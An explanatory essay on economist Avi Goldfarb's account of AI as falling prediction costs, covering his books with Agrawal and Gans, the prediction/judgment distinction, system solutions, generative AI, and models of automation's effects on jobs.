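# Avi Goldfarb on generative AI and ChatGPT as prediction technology

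## The prediction framework before ChatGPT

Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, where he holds a chair in artificial intelligence and healthcare and teaches marketing. He and two Rotman colleagues, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, are best known for describing artificial intelligence (AI) as a fall in the cost of prediction. They set out this view in their 2018 book for managers, *Prediction Machines*. Their second book, *Power and Prediction*, came out on 15 November 2022. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The AI that businesses used in 2018 mostly scored, ranked and classified things. The new models write essays and computer programs, which raises the question of how much of the earlier account still applies.

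Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb developed the framework after watching startups. Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a program that helps science-based companies grow, and Goldfarb became its chief data scientist. Agrawal holds Rotman's chair in entrepreneurship and innovation, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), and Gans holds a chair in technical innovation. In the institute's podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, recorded a month before ChatGPT appeared, Goldfarb recalled that a company in the lab's first year, around 2012, said it was using AI to discover drugs, which seemed crazy to him. Over the next few years the number of AI startups grew from a few to a great many, and the three economists, who had built their careers on studying the internet, turned to AI.

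### Three ideas from 2018

Goldfarb summarized *Prediction Machines* as three ideas in a 2026 episode of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping Economics*. He has changed his mind about which idea matters most, but the ideas are the same.

The first is that AI lowers the cost of prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define prediction in the statistical sense, as using existing data to fill in missing information, which need not be about the future. A bank predicts when it estimates whether a borrower will repay, and a doctor predicts when working out which disease is causing a patient's symptoms. They chose the word because nearly all the recent progress in AI had come from machine learning, a branch of computational statistics. They said explicitly that prediction covered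 one aspect of intelligence and that a machine able to do everything people do would be different.

The second idea is that people find unforeseen uses for a thing once it becomes cheap. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's example was the computer, which they saw as a machine for cheap arithmetic. Their 2018 workshop slides, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, put a falling curve for the cost of arithmetic beside one for the cost of prediction. Accounting was an obvious use for computers because accountants already did arithmetic for a living. Few people had thought of photographs, letters or music as arithmetic problems, yet computers came to handle all of them. How far the new uses spread depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recall the story that Thomas Watson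 of IBM once put world demand at five computers. If he did say it, he was assuming that demand would hardly respond to price.

The third idea concerns complements, which are things that become more valuable when something else gets cheaper. When the price of coffee falls, people buy more coffee and therefore more cream and sugar. The authors named two complements to machine prediction, data and judgment. The machine needs data to predict. Judgment means knowing which predictions to make, what each outcome is worth, and what to do with a prediction. In the 2019 paper, Agrawal and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean evaluating the payoffs of different outcomes. They also insist that a prediction has no value unless somebody has a decision to make with it.

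### What a prediction leaves undecided

In a 2025 talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *The Disruptive Economics of AI*, Goldfarb used a scene from the film *I, Robot* to explain the difference between prediction and judgment. After a car accident, Detective Spooner (Will Smith) and a young girl are sinking into a river, and a robot can save only one of them. It predicts that Spooner has a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, so it saves Spooner. He has hated robots ever since. He says that 11% was more than enough and that a human being would have known that.

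The two percentages are predictions, and choosing whom to save also requires putting a value on each life. Let *M* be the value of the man's survival and *G* the value of the girl's, and suppose that whoever the robot leaves behind drowns. Going to the man is then worth 0.45 × *M* on average, and going to the girl is worth 0.11 × *G*. If the two lives count equally, going to the man is worth about four times as much. The robot did count them equally, which Goldfarb attributes to the engineers and ethicists who, in the world of the film, must have built in the principle that a life is a life.

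The robot should go to the girl instead of Spooner when 0.11 × *G* is greater than 0.45 × *M*, that is, when her life counts for more than about 4.1 times as much as his (0.45/0.11). Someone who counted her life four times as heavily would still send the robot to Spooner, but only narrowly (0.44 against 0.45). At five times, the robot should go to the girl (0.55 against 0.45).

A better prediction can change that threshold. If the girl's chance had been 30%, the robot would have tried to save her at any weight above 1.5. But better predictions can't determine what the weight should be. Spooner may not have been weighing the lives this way at all, since "more than enough" sounds more like a rule that a child comes first whenever she has a reasonable chance. That rule is also a judgment, and the engineers could have built it in instead.

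Goldfarb concludes that machines make predictions and people make decisions, even when no one is present as the machine acts. People can build their judgment into the machine beforehand if they can specify what it should do for every prediction it might make. He applied the same reasoning to press reports that Amazon was automatically firing warehouse workers whose productivity scores fell too low. He told the Technology Policy Institute that much of the reporting was wrong, but that even on the reported facts, someone at headquarters had chosen the measure and the cut-off, and had taken a decision away from warehouse managers. His claim is as much about responsibility as technology, and he limited it to the prediction tools of the day and of the near future. He said the economics would be different for a machine that could do nearly everything people do.

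Cheaper prediction does not make every kind of judgment more valuable, and a simple model in the 2018 slides helps explain why. A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and she chooses the safe one when she does not know the state of the world. With probability *e*, she learns the state for certain from a machine, and in half of those cases it is good enough for her to take the risk. She therefore takes the risk 30% of the time with a machine that succeeds 60% of the time, and half the time with a perfect one.

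Agrawal and colleagues then treat judgment as the ability to recognize that a risky action has a hidden cost or offers a hidden opportunity. In their model, better prediction leads people to take the risky action more often. The ability to spot hidden costs is therefore a complement to prediction, because it helps people who were about to take the risk, whereas the ability to spot hidden opportunities helps those who were about to play safe and can lose value as prediction improves.

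### From tasks to systems

Up to this point, Goldfarb and his co-authors had analysed work one task at a time. In a 2019 paper, they examined what happens to labour when a machine takes over the predictions in a job, and they identified four possible effects. The machine may replace the person who made the prediction, as in demand forecasting. Automating the decision that follows may also become worthwhile, as in a self-driving car that can react faster than any driver. Better predictions may instead help a person make better decisions. For example, one startup had built a pen-like camera that predicted, with more than 90% accuracy, whether a piece of brain tissue was cancerous while the surgeon was still operating. Prediction could also make possible new decisions that had been too uncertain to attempt, although they found few examples of this. They declined to predict the net effect on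 jobs.

Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that the economist Tim Bresnahan took him aside at a summer conference and said that he "hated our GPT paper", because it rested on a task-based model and, in his view, meaningful change does not happen that way. GPT here means general purpose technology and is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT. Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in 1995 to describe a technology that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention among its users.

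Bresnahan gives his reasons in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021). Companies were already earning hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue from AI, chiefly by using it to match consumers with products and to run user interfaces, and in neither use had a machine replaced a human at a particular task. An online shop's recommendation engine, for example, sorts a million products for each visitor, which no clerk ever did. Where machines did replace people, whole systems of production replaced other systems, at least as much because of what they could offer customers as because they cut costs. If Bresnahan is right, a list of the tasks a machine can perform is a poor way to predict what it will change.

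His objection led to the authors' work on systems, according to Goldfarb. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) presents a formal model of an organization whose tasks depend on one another. It starts from the premise that good predictions make decisions more varied, because people stop treating every case alike, and that variety in one department causes problems for the next. An organization can protect itself by splitting into modules that hardly affect each other, which makes AI easier to adopt but gives up the benefits of working closely together. The authors found that AI does better in an organization that has kept its parts connected, provided the departments have some way to coordinate.

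For example, some hospitals, including SickKids in Toronto, use AI in triage, where staff judge how urgent each patient's condition is. In *Power and prediction*, a University of Toronto interview about the second book, Goldfarb said that better triage may send more patients for a particular test, and the hospital must then change how it staffs the test and where it offers it. If the prediction of a heart attack becomes good enough, the patient can skip the test and go straight to treatment. By that stage, the hospital is rearranging several departments around the prediction as well as improving triage.

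*Power and Prediction* turned this into advice for managers. A point solution replaces one step in an existing workflow with an AI tool. A system solution redesigns the workflow, or the whole organization, around what the technology makes possible. Goldfarb used taxis to illustrate the difference for the Technology Policy Institute. A new study had found that an AI tool for predicting where passengers would want a ride narrowed the gap between middling taxi drivers and the best ones by 14%, making it a useful point solution. Uber combined route predictions with digital dispatch to create a different kind of transport business. Goldfarb added that investors at the Creative Destruction Lab tended to push startups towards point solutions because customers could easily measure the benefit, although the biggest successes had come from new systems.

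The word "power" in the title refers to who gets to decide. Once a machine supplies the prediction, the person who used to make it may no longer be the right person to make the decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) argue in *From prediction to transformation* that when predictions become very accurate, the right to decide moves to wherever judgment is still needed. That shift can cause conflict, as it did in Flint, Michigan, where lead had poisoned the drinking water and two professors built an algorithm to predict which houses had lead pipes. By Goldfarb's account, about 80% of the pipes the city dug up using these predictions contained lead. Residents whose pipes stayed in the ground complained, and politicians ordered crews to go street by street instead, which seemed fairer. The hit rate fell to about 20%, then rose to about 70% after a court ordered the city to follow the predictions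 again. The politicians had made their own judgment about fairness, and because the prediction was now separate from the decision, everyone could see how much that judgment lowered the hit rate.

The second book also grew partly out of disappointment. The authors had expected a revolution soon after 2018, but Goldfarb told the University of Toronto that by 2021 most of the businesses they dealt with had found only incremental uses for AI. "We were wrong", the three write in their preface, as quoted in a review from the IET, a British engineering institution, although they still thought their economic model useful. They called the period they were living through "the between times", which the Prediction Machines page for *Power and Prediction* defines as the phase after people have witnessed the power of a technology and before its widespread adoption. The White House's *An Economic Framework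 for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) later used the phrase.

Goldfarb acknowledged two possible explanations for AI's slow start: AI was less exciting than he and his co-authors had thought, or it was as important as steam and electricity and would need as much reorganization. A few years of modest results were consistent with both. They assumed the second was right, largely because of historical precedent, especially electrification. Bresnahan, who had first pushed them towards systems, was more guarded about AI itself. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he describes the early commercial uses as narrow but extremely profitable, and argues that AI will need some new innovations before it becomes a general purpose technology across many sectors.

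### On the eve of ChatGPT

The framework included language from the start. *Prediction Machines* treats machine translation as a huge potential use, in which the machine predicts the French words that match the meaning of the English ones. The 2019 paper added an example closer to ChatGPT, a Google email feature called Smart Reply that reads an incoming message and writes three possible short answers. Agrawal and colleagues described writing a reply as a prediction problem and left the decision about what to send to the user. They reported that within weeks of Google making the feature a default setting in 2018, it was generating 10% of all replies sent through the service.

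They did not foresee how far that example would go. Goldfarb told the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that when people asked him in 2017 and 2018 which skills to learn, he would say that driving and radiology seemed to be in trouble, while writing and coding seemed inherently human. In the October 2022 interview, a host asked him about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and about new programs that drew pictures from written descriptions. He found the technology "really cool" but the talk about it "a little underwhelming", because people were discussing it as a set of point solutions, such as a cheaper way to do a graphic designer's work. He wanted to know what else people might do once graphic design was abundant.

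His answer was mostly about pictures, with little about text. When the hosts of Justified Posteriors asked in 2026 whether it was fair to say that he had not had large language models in mind in 2018, he replied "Not really" and pointed to the passages on translation. He said the arrival of ChatGPT was not there, nor was the way it changed how people interact with machines and think about AI.

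## Is generative AI still prediction?

In November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb published a Harvard Business Review article titled "Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine". Goldfarb had taken the same position in a 2023 interview with UX Magazine. He said the changes had come faster than he expected but had not altered his thinking, because writing had turned out to be a prediction problem. This is a good account of how the models work, but it is less clear how much it reveals about what they will be able to do.

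### From the next word to a useful answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the actual next token. Given "The cat sat on the", a trained model might assign 60% to "mat" and 10% to "floor". To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It does not always pick the most likely token, so the same question can get different answers. The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, put the training text of the latest models at about 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read.

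So far, this is prediction in Goldfarb's sense almost by definition, because the model uses data to fill in missing information, namely the next token.

A model with only this training continues a text rather than answering a question, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well on the second model. Goldfarb includes this step in his description. He told the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 2025 that ChatGPT predicts the words that are "most helpful, honest, and harmless in response to your query".

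Calling a helpful reply a prediction stretches the word a little. When a model guesses the next token of an existing document, its guess can be compared with the right answer. No existing document contains the most helpful reply to a new question. The model is still filling in missing information, but the developers decide what counts as helpful when they instruct the raters and choose which ratings to use.

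Goldfarb's other examples, including translation, work the same way. If someone asks for an astronaut on a horse in the style of Andy Warhol, the program predicts what the person has in mind by combining what it has learned from images of horses, astronauts and Warhol's style. It does not look the picture up in a database.

His hardest case is the AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps. Goldfarb imagined one that plans a holiday by working out the destination, airline, hotel and routes, and then buys the tickets. He described all of this as filling in missing information. But buying a ticket looks like a decision under his own distinction between predictions and what people do with them. The example fits the framework better if the agent makes the predictions and the traveller has delegated some of the decisions to it in advance.

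### Why he keeps the label

Goldfarb admits that nobody would naturally call holiday planning a prediction, but he keeps the word because of what it implies for users. One implication is that the agent's choices are uncertain. An agent that recommends Florida is guessing, and the traveller might have preferred San Diego. Users therefore have to decide how often the agent should check with them. They will probably want to approve the destination of an expensive holiday, but they may let the agent settle cheap details alone.

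The prediction label also draws attention to data, although he has qualified his original advice about it. He told the podcast Justified Posteriors in May 2026 that in the first stage of training a large model, one body of text is much like another and developers just need more of it. AI companies seem to value particular data for the later stages. For a business that uses AI, what data it owns now matters less than whether it wants to shape the model's behaviour itself or leave that to the supplier. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, thought that training a weaker model on a company's own data had so far mostly been a bad bet.

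Leaving it to the supplier means delegating judgment. Goldfarb told the San Francisco Fed that the values of the leaders of xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok), OpenAI, Anthropic or Cohere end up in their models, so the same question can get different answers from different companies. He advises managers to decide what they want to achieve before they meet vendors, who will otherwise persuade them that they always wanted what the product does well. He described a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organization and used to build tools, but now has more than 20 people bringing him products every week and chooses one or two.

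Goldfarb saw no reason for governments to decide which values a model should have, as long as there is enough competition for customers to choose among them. A year later he told the podcast that, in the extreme case, a few companies would hold extraordinary power, because AI spreads their judgment to everyone who uses their models.

### Two kinds of judgment

By then, "judgment" had come to cover several different skills. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate two of them in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, whose title comes from Steve Jobs's comparison of computers to bicycles. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see that something could be started or improved. Payoff judgment is the ability to know what to do in a given situation. Both differ from implementation, the work of carrying out an idea, which the authors assume a tool such as a computer can partly replace.

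Their simplest model describes a designer who improves a product step by step. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the work stops the first time she fails to spot one. If each improvement is worth *M* after subtracting the effort, the whole process is worth

*V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ).

Suppose design software raises *M* from 1 to 1.5. A designer with a γ of 0.5 finds one improvement on average, so the software raises her total from 1 to 1.5. A designer with a γ of 0.8 finds four, so her total rises from 4 to 6. The same software adds four times as much to the second designer's total. In the model, opportunity judgment always complements the tool because it determines how many times a person uses it.

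Payoff judgment is less straightforward, because it complements an AI tool only if the tool doesn't reduce people's effort too much. In the paper's medical example, a doctor gets a diagnosis from AI and must then choose a treatment. A correct diagnosis is more useful to a doctor who can treat the disease, but people also put in less effort when they have a good tool. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If she relaxes a little and the AI still brings her to 90%, her skill in choosing treatments becomes more valuable. If she relaxes so much that she ends up at 75%, the tool may still be worth having for the work it saves, but the drop in accuracy is a greater loss for a doctor who would have known how to act on a correct diagnosis. Accuracy always rises in the paper's medical example, but it can fall in the general model.

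A writer using generative AI needs both skills, first to notice that there is something to say and later to judge whether the draft does the job. Agrawal and colleagues found little evidence that measures the skills separately. The closest was a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool made weaker debaters clearer, while stronger ones improved in areas such as credibility and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues plausibly interpret clarity as implementation and the rest as judgment, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

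The new result seems to contradict their 2018 finding that better prediction can make the ability to spot hidden opportunities less valuable. But the 2018 model concerned a single choice between a safe action and a risky one, while the 2025 model concerns how often someone sees a further thing worth doing. The 2025 model also treats γ as a fixed trait of the person. A chatbot can suggest the next improvement as well as carry it out, and when it makes the suggestion, the model no longer implies that the result always holds.

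### Does the definition rule anything out?

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define prediction most broadly as using known information to generate new information. Taken literally, that would include a pocket calculator. They did exclude the rule-based AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s, for which human experts wrote out the steps. But a chess program of that kind also generates new information, a move, from known information, the position. It differs from machine learning because it follows written rules, whereas a learning system finds patterns in examples. Adding learning from examples to the definition would exclude calculators and rule-based programs, but still include every leading AI model.

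Calling these models prediction machines sets no limit on what they can do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported the result in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The "just" in "just a prediction machine" can suggest a machine that only rephrases familiar text, which would make such a proof seem impossible. Goldfarb did not read the phrase that way, and he told the San Francisco Fed that he had no strong view on how soon machines might do almost all human work. But he could not use the framework to tell which tasks would come first, since in 2018 he had expected writing and coding to stay human.

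The definition is more useful as a guide to handling a model's output. A model can produce a brilliant argument with a mistake in the middle, and one false step invalidates a proof. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". The checker follows fixed rules, so it falls outside the 2019 definition. Mathematicians could rely on the result without trusting the model that had helped find it. Few business decisions come with such a checker, so for most of them the advice to treat an answer as uncertain still applies, however able the model is.

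### Can a machine predict judgment?

The economic argument depends on judgment being different from prediction. If a machine can predict judgment too, progress in AI makes judgment cheaper, and judgment stops being the scarce skill that gains in value. In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could exercise judgment, because AI at the time could not determine how much a person values different outcomes.

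In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues had already observed that prediction might come to replace judgment. When a person overrules a machine because of some hidden cost, the machine can record that as data, and after enough cases it may learn to predict when such costs arise. They expected three things to slow this down: some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from; people may refuse to share private information; and workers who are training their own replacement have a reason to sabotage the training.

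The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was blunter at the 2017 conference where the economists presented their work. He saw no reason to reserve the evaluation of outcomes for humans (Kahneman 2019, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*). He argued that people respond differently to the same thing on different occasions, and that a program that learned from someone's choices could leave out this noise and choose better for that person. He cited research in which a simple equation, built to imitate a clinician's judgments, predicted the real outcomes better than the clinician did. Researchers could check those predictions against what happened, but there is often no outcome against which to check a person's values. Removing the noise from someone's past choices helps only if the underlying pattern is what that person wants.

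The economist Andrea Prat took the other side in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019). He considered a university that uses AI to select students. The algorithm may predict an applicant's grades quite well, but the university also cares whether its graduates become inspiring, successful and ethical people, and it does not know how grades relate to that. He concluded that judgment is a different kind of problem that big data cannot solve. Goldfarb remembers the comment differently. He told Justified Posteriors that Prat had covered the idea that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgment, so that people "move up the stack" to higher-level choices. Kahneman's printed remarks are much closer to that idea than Prat's are.

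The 2019 assumption has held up poorly. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is a way of predicting their evaluations, and it works well enough for commercial products. When Fradkin and his co-host, Seth Benzell, asked whether prediction was taking over judgment, Goldfarb agreed that it could but described some limits. There may never be enough data about some judgments, and tastes change. Nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice, so past data alone can't show which choice was better. Fradkin pointed out that humans have that problem too, and Goldfarb agreed.

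Benzell tried to find a human advantage with an example from Hong Kong. Umbrellas usually mean rain, but during the protests there they meant a demonstration, and a machine trained only on past data might get this wrong. Goldfarb called that a failure of prediction. He thought judgment came in when someone who relied on umbrellas to decide whether to water the plants had to choose between paying for a better forecast and running the sprinklers anyway. Fradkin replied that a model might already be able to make that choice.

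Goldfarb then asked how people should behave when a model is right 99.99% of the time, and whether they should behave differently at 99.9999%. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make one error a day at the first rate and one every hundred days at the second. Whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on how large a loss an error causes and who bears it. A machine could estimate much of that too, but someone has to decide whose losses to count.

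Goldfarb's fallback argument is that machines meant to serve people will always need to be told what people want. This is hard to dispute if the machines do have that purpose, and he thinks the world is a long way from the point where this is the only role left for people. But it is a weaker claim than the one in the 2018 book, because a person can keep the final say over a machine's goals without having much work to do or being paid for it.

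### Theories and past data

Prat raised another difficulty, more directly about prediction itself. Once a university changes how it selects students, applicants change how they apply, and the old data no longer describe them. The university has no data yet on how people will respond to the new system, so it needs a theory of their behaviour.

Felin and Holweg agree that AI predicts from data, but they argue that this is why it cannot replace human reasoning. People start from theories about causes, which may contradict the available evidence, and then run experiments to produce new evidence. Their main example is the Wright brothers, who divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what data to look for. Felin and Holweg see language models as a generalized form of translation that finds new ways of saying what people have already said and produces new knowledge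 only by fluke.

They illustrate this with an imagined language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to that year. Most of the texts place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model would call Galileo deluded, because it treats the most frequent claim as the true one. It would also be more likely to endorse the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular among educated people.

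The thought experiment describes a model that has only learned to continue text. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and they reward correct answers even if people have rarely written them down. The Riemann proof counts directly against the claim about flukes, since for more than 160 years there had been no correct proof to copy. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof without observing the world, whereas Galileo needed a telescope to check his claims. Felin and Holweg themselves allowed that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay on business strategy, cites their work and still counts causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations.

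Goldfarb's framework does not depend on whether prediction captures the core of human intelligence, and he and his co-authors took no position on that question in the 2019 chapter. He has since commented on a related question, telling the podcast that language models seem fairly good at problems that require a model of the world. He suspected that they build one from the language they learn from, though he knew of no rigorous work on this.

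The two camps also agree more than their titles suggest. Felin and Holweg regard formulating a new problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's 2025 paper introduces opportunity judgment with Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. The Riemann hypothesis so far fits a division of labour in which people formulate problems and AI helps solve them. A person posed it in 1859, and in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

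### The idea that moved to first place

Asked on Justified Posteriors what *Prediction Machines* had got wrong, Goldfarb answered partly by re-ranking its three ideas. For three or four years after 2018, he and his co-authors concentrated on the first and third, cheaper prediction and its complements. They told managers to look for prediction problems in their organizations, then find the data and work out what mattered to them. The second idea, that people find unforeseen uses for whatever becomes cheap, "kind of got lost", but by May 2026 he thought it was "maybe the biggest one".

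Goldfarb still held that the technology is computational statistics "under the hood", and that data and judgment remain useful. But he no longer thought that people use AI by identifying prediction problems. People who play music on a computer don't start by looking for an arithmetic problem, even though the computer is doing arithmetic. Similarly, someone who wants a contract summarized or a program written has little reason to ask first whether the task is a prediction.

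## Who gains when AI can write, code and diagnose

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb published the Harvard Business Review article "ChatGPT and How AI Disrupts Industries". Goldfarb has often used taxi drivers to show that disruption affects different workers in different ways.

### Taxi drivers and writers

Since 1865, London's taxi drivers have had to pass "The Knowledge", a test on the city's streets. Most spend three or four years studying for it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) point out in *The Turing Transformation* that anyone with a phone now gets the same skill for free. Once Uber and Lyft added digital dispatch, almost anyone with a car could do the work. Goldfarb told the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 2025 that many more people now drive for a living, including people who had struggled to find other jobs, but each driver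 earns less. People who could drive but couldn't get into the trade gained, while established taxi drivers lost out.

He made a similar case about writing in his 2023 interview with UX Magazine. Few people write for a living, but he thought that poor writing holds back millions of others, for whom writing complements another skill. A small business owner, for example, has to write to customers, and if a chatbot can turn her notes into a clear letter, her other skills become worth more. Goldfarb acknowledged that professional writers might end up worse off, and said that he and his co-authors had not done the detailed research needed to compare the two groups. He let his students use ChatGPT for assignments but stopped making allowances for grammatical errors.

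The comparison with taxis works less well for professional writers. Somebody still has to drive a car that has a navigation app, so drivers whose expertise the app replaced can keep working at lower pay. A model that writes a complete product description may leave the copywriter with nothing to do except check it.

### Should engineers aim for augmentation?

Some economists want researchers to build a different kind of AI. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that too much effort goes into automation, where a machine does what a person already does, and too little into augmentation, where a machine helps people do new things. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

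Brynjolfsson is concerned with power as well as pay. Much of the knowledge a business needs is in its employees' heads, and they can take it with them when they leave. This helps them insist on a share of the earnings and a say in decisions. Once the knowledge is in a machine, the machine's owner controls it. A government could still tax the owners and share out the money, but people the economy no longer needed would have little power to stop anyone from ending this.

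He also thinks copying people is the less valuable goal. Suppose Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and a life of leisure, but machines would still have treated the sick by bleeding them. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

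Brynjolfsson sees researchers, managers and policymakers all favouring automation anyway. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible. Managers can replace one step of a process with a machine and easily measure the saving, much as with what Goldfarb calls a point solution. US law taxes labour more heavily than equipment. Employers also don't bear the full cost of a lost job, because some of it falls on the worker's community.

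The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related case for government action. In *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* (2021), he identifies automation as a major cause of rising inequality in the United States and of falling real wages among less-educated workers. He argues that policy could redirect AI towards shared growth. In education, for example, he contrasts automated grading with tools that help teachers adapt a lesson to each student, which could increase demand for teachers. In *Rebalancing AI* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson also reject the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity will by itself raise wages and spread prosperity. They say history does not support it.

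Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argued in *Do we want less automation?*, published in Science, that automating some tasks can augment workers elsewhere. Explaining the argument on Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb said that computers and the internet augmented people, since no human can do what they do, yet inequality rose. He hypothesizes that these technologies mostly helped people who were good at abstract thinking and already doing well. A technology that automated the work of highly paid people might reduce inequality.

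His main example is medicine. Doctors earn high pay partly because they spend about ten years in higher education, largely learning to diagnose illness and choose treatments. If a machine did both well, someone with two to four years of training, closer to a social worker's, might do much of the job and be better at reassuring patients. The same machine would automate part of the doctor's work and augment the nurse's. Goldfarb stressed that this could happen but mostly hasn't yet.

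*The Turing Transformation* illustrates the disagreement with a small model adapted from one of Acemoglu's. A job has two tasks, and only some workers have the skill for the first. Suppose a skilled worker produces 1 unit a day doing both and earns that much, while everyone else earns 0.6 in self-employment. An AI then takes over the skilled task, so anyone can spend the whole day on the other one and in principle produce 2 units. Separating the tasks wastes 40% of that, and the AI costs 30% of what remains, leaving 0.84 per worker (2 × 0.6 × 0.7). If workers receive all of it, the skilled worker's earnings fall by 16% and everyone else's rise by 40%.

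In Acemoglu's version every worker is skilled, so the same AI could only push pay down. Agrawal and colleagues get a more optimistic result by adding people whom the skill requirement had kept out. Their result also requires employers to compete for all these workers; otherwise pay could stay near 0.6. It depends on the price of the AI too: if the supplier charged 50% of output instead of 30%, each worker would be left with 0.6, and the newcomers would gain nothing. The example of doctors and nurses is a good answer to fears about inequality between workers, but it does not address Brynjolfsson's point about who owns the machine.

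Steering is also difficult in practice. On the podcast, Fradkin thought it was very hard to predict whether a technology would automate or augment, and ridiculous to base taxes on the difference. Goldfarb agreed that this was hard to predict. He found it more plausible to tax capital more heavily relative to labour, which would not require officials to pick technologies, but said he was not enough of a macroeconomist to have a strong view. He had told the San Francisco Fed that governments did not obviously need new tools to help displaced workers, but did need to make sure the existing safety net could cope if, for example, machines suddenly took over auditing or much of programming.

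### When a machine does half the job

A machine can take over half of a worker's tasks without eliminating half of the job. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas discusses a well-known 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who found that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of US workers. They measured where AI could be useful, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of lost jobs.

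In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that such measures overstate job losses when the tasks in a job depend on each other. They build on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, named after the faulty O-ring seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's theory, one bad step can ruin a whole product, so the quality of the steps should be multiplied, not added.

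When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, she can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Suppose a worker splits an eight-hour day equally among four tasks, and her output is the product of their qualities. If each task has a quality of 1, her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine then does two of the tasks as well as she did, she can spend four hours on each of the other two. If quality rises in proportion to time, those two now have a quality of 2, and output is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Output would still rise if the machine did its two tasks only a little over half as well as she did.

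It also makes the rest of her job harder to automate. In the table, *θ* is the quality of the machine's work. The last column shows how high *θ* must be for giving the machine one more task to raise output, ignoring the machine's cost.

| Tasks automated | Her hours on each remaining task | Output | Machine quality needed for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.37*θ* | 0.42 |
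| 2 | 4 | 4*θ*² | 0.59 |
| 3 | 8 | 4*θ*³ | 1 |
| 4 | – | *θ*⁴ | 4 |

If a worker divides her day equally among four tasks, and the quality of her work on each is proportional to the time she spends on it, then a machine less than half as good as she is at one task is worth using, because it frees her time for the other three. Once only one task is left, she spends all day on it, so a machine must be four times as good as she was at the start to be worth using for that task too.

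Doing the last task doesn't protect her indefinitely, though. If the other three tasks are automated, having her do the fourth instead of the machine adds 3 units of output when the machine's quality is 1, 16 when it is 2, 27 when it is 3, and none when it is 4. A reader commenting on Imas's essay summed up the message to white-collar workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Gans also says in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the employer then has a better alternative to the worker.

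The focus mechanism depends on people doing better work when they have more time. On Justified Posteriors, Benzell doubted that this was always true. A basketball player needs to be tall and agile, and automating height would not make anyone more agile. He also suspected that some doctors would never have a good bedside manner, however much time they had. In the example above, if extra time made no difference, the two remaining tasks would stay at a quality of 1, and automation would raise output only if the machine did better work than she had.

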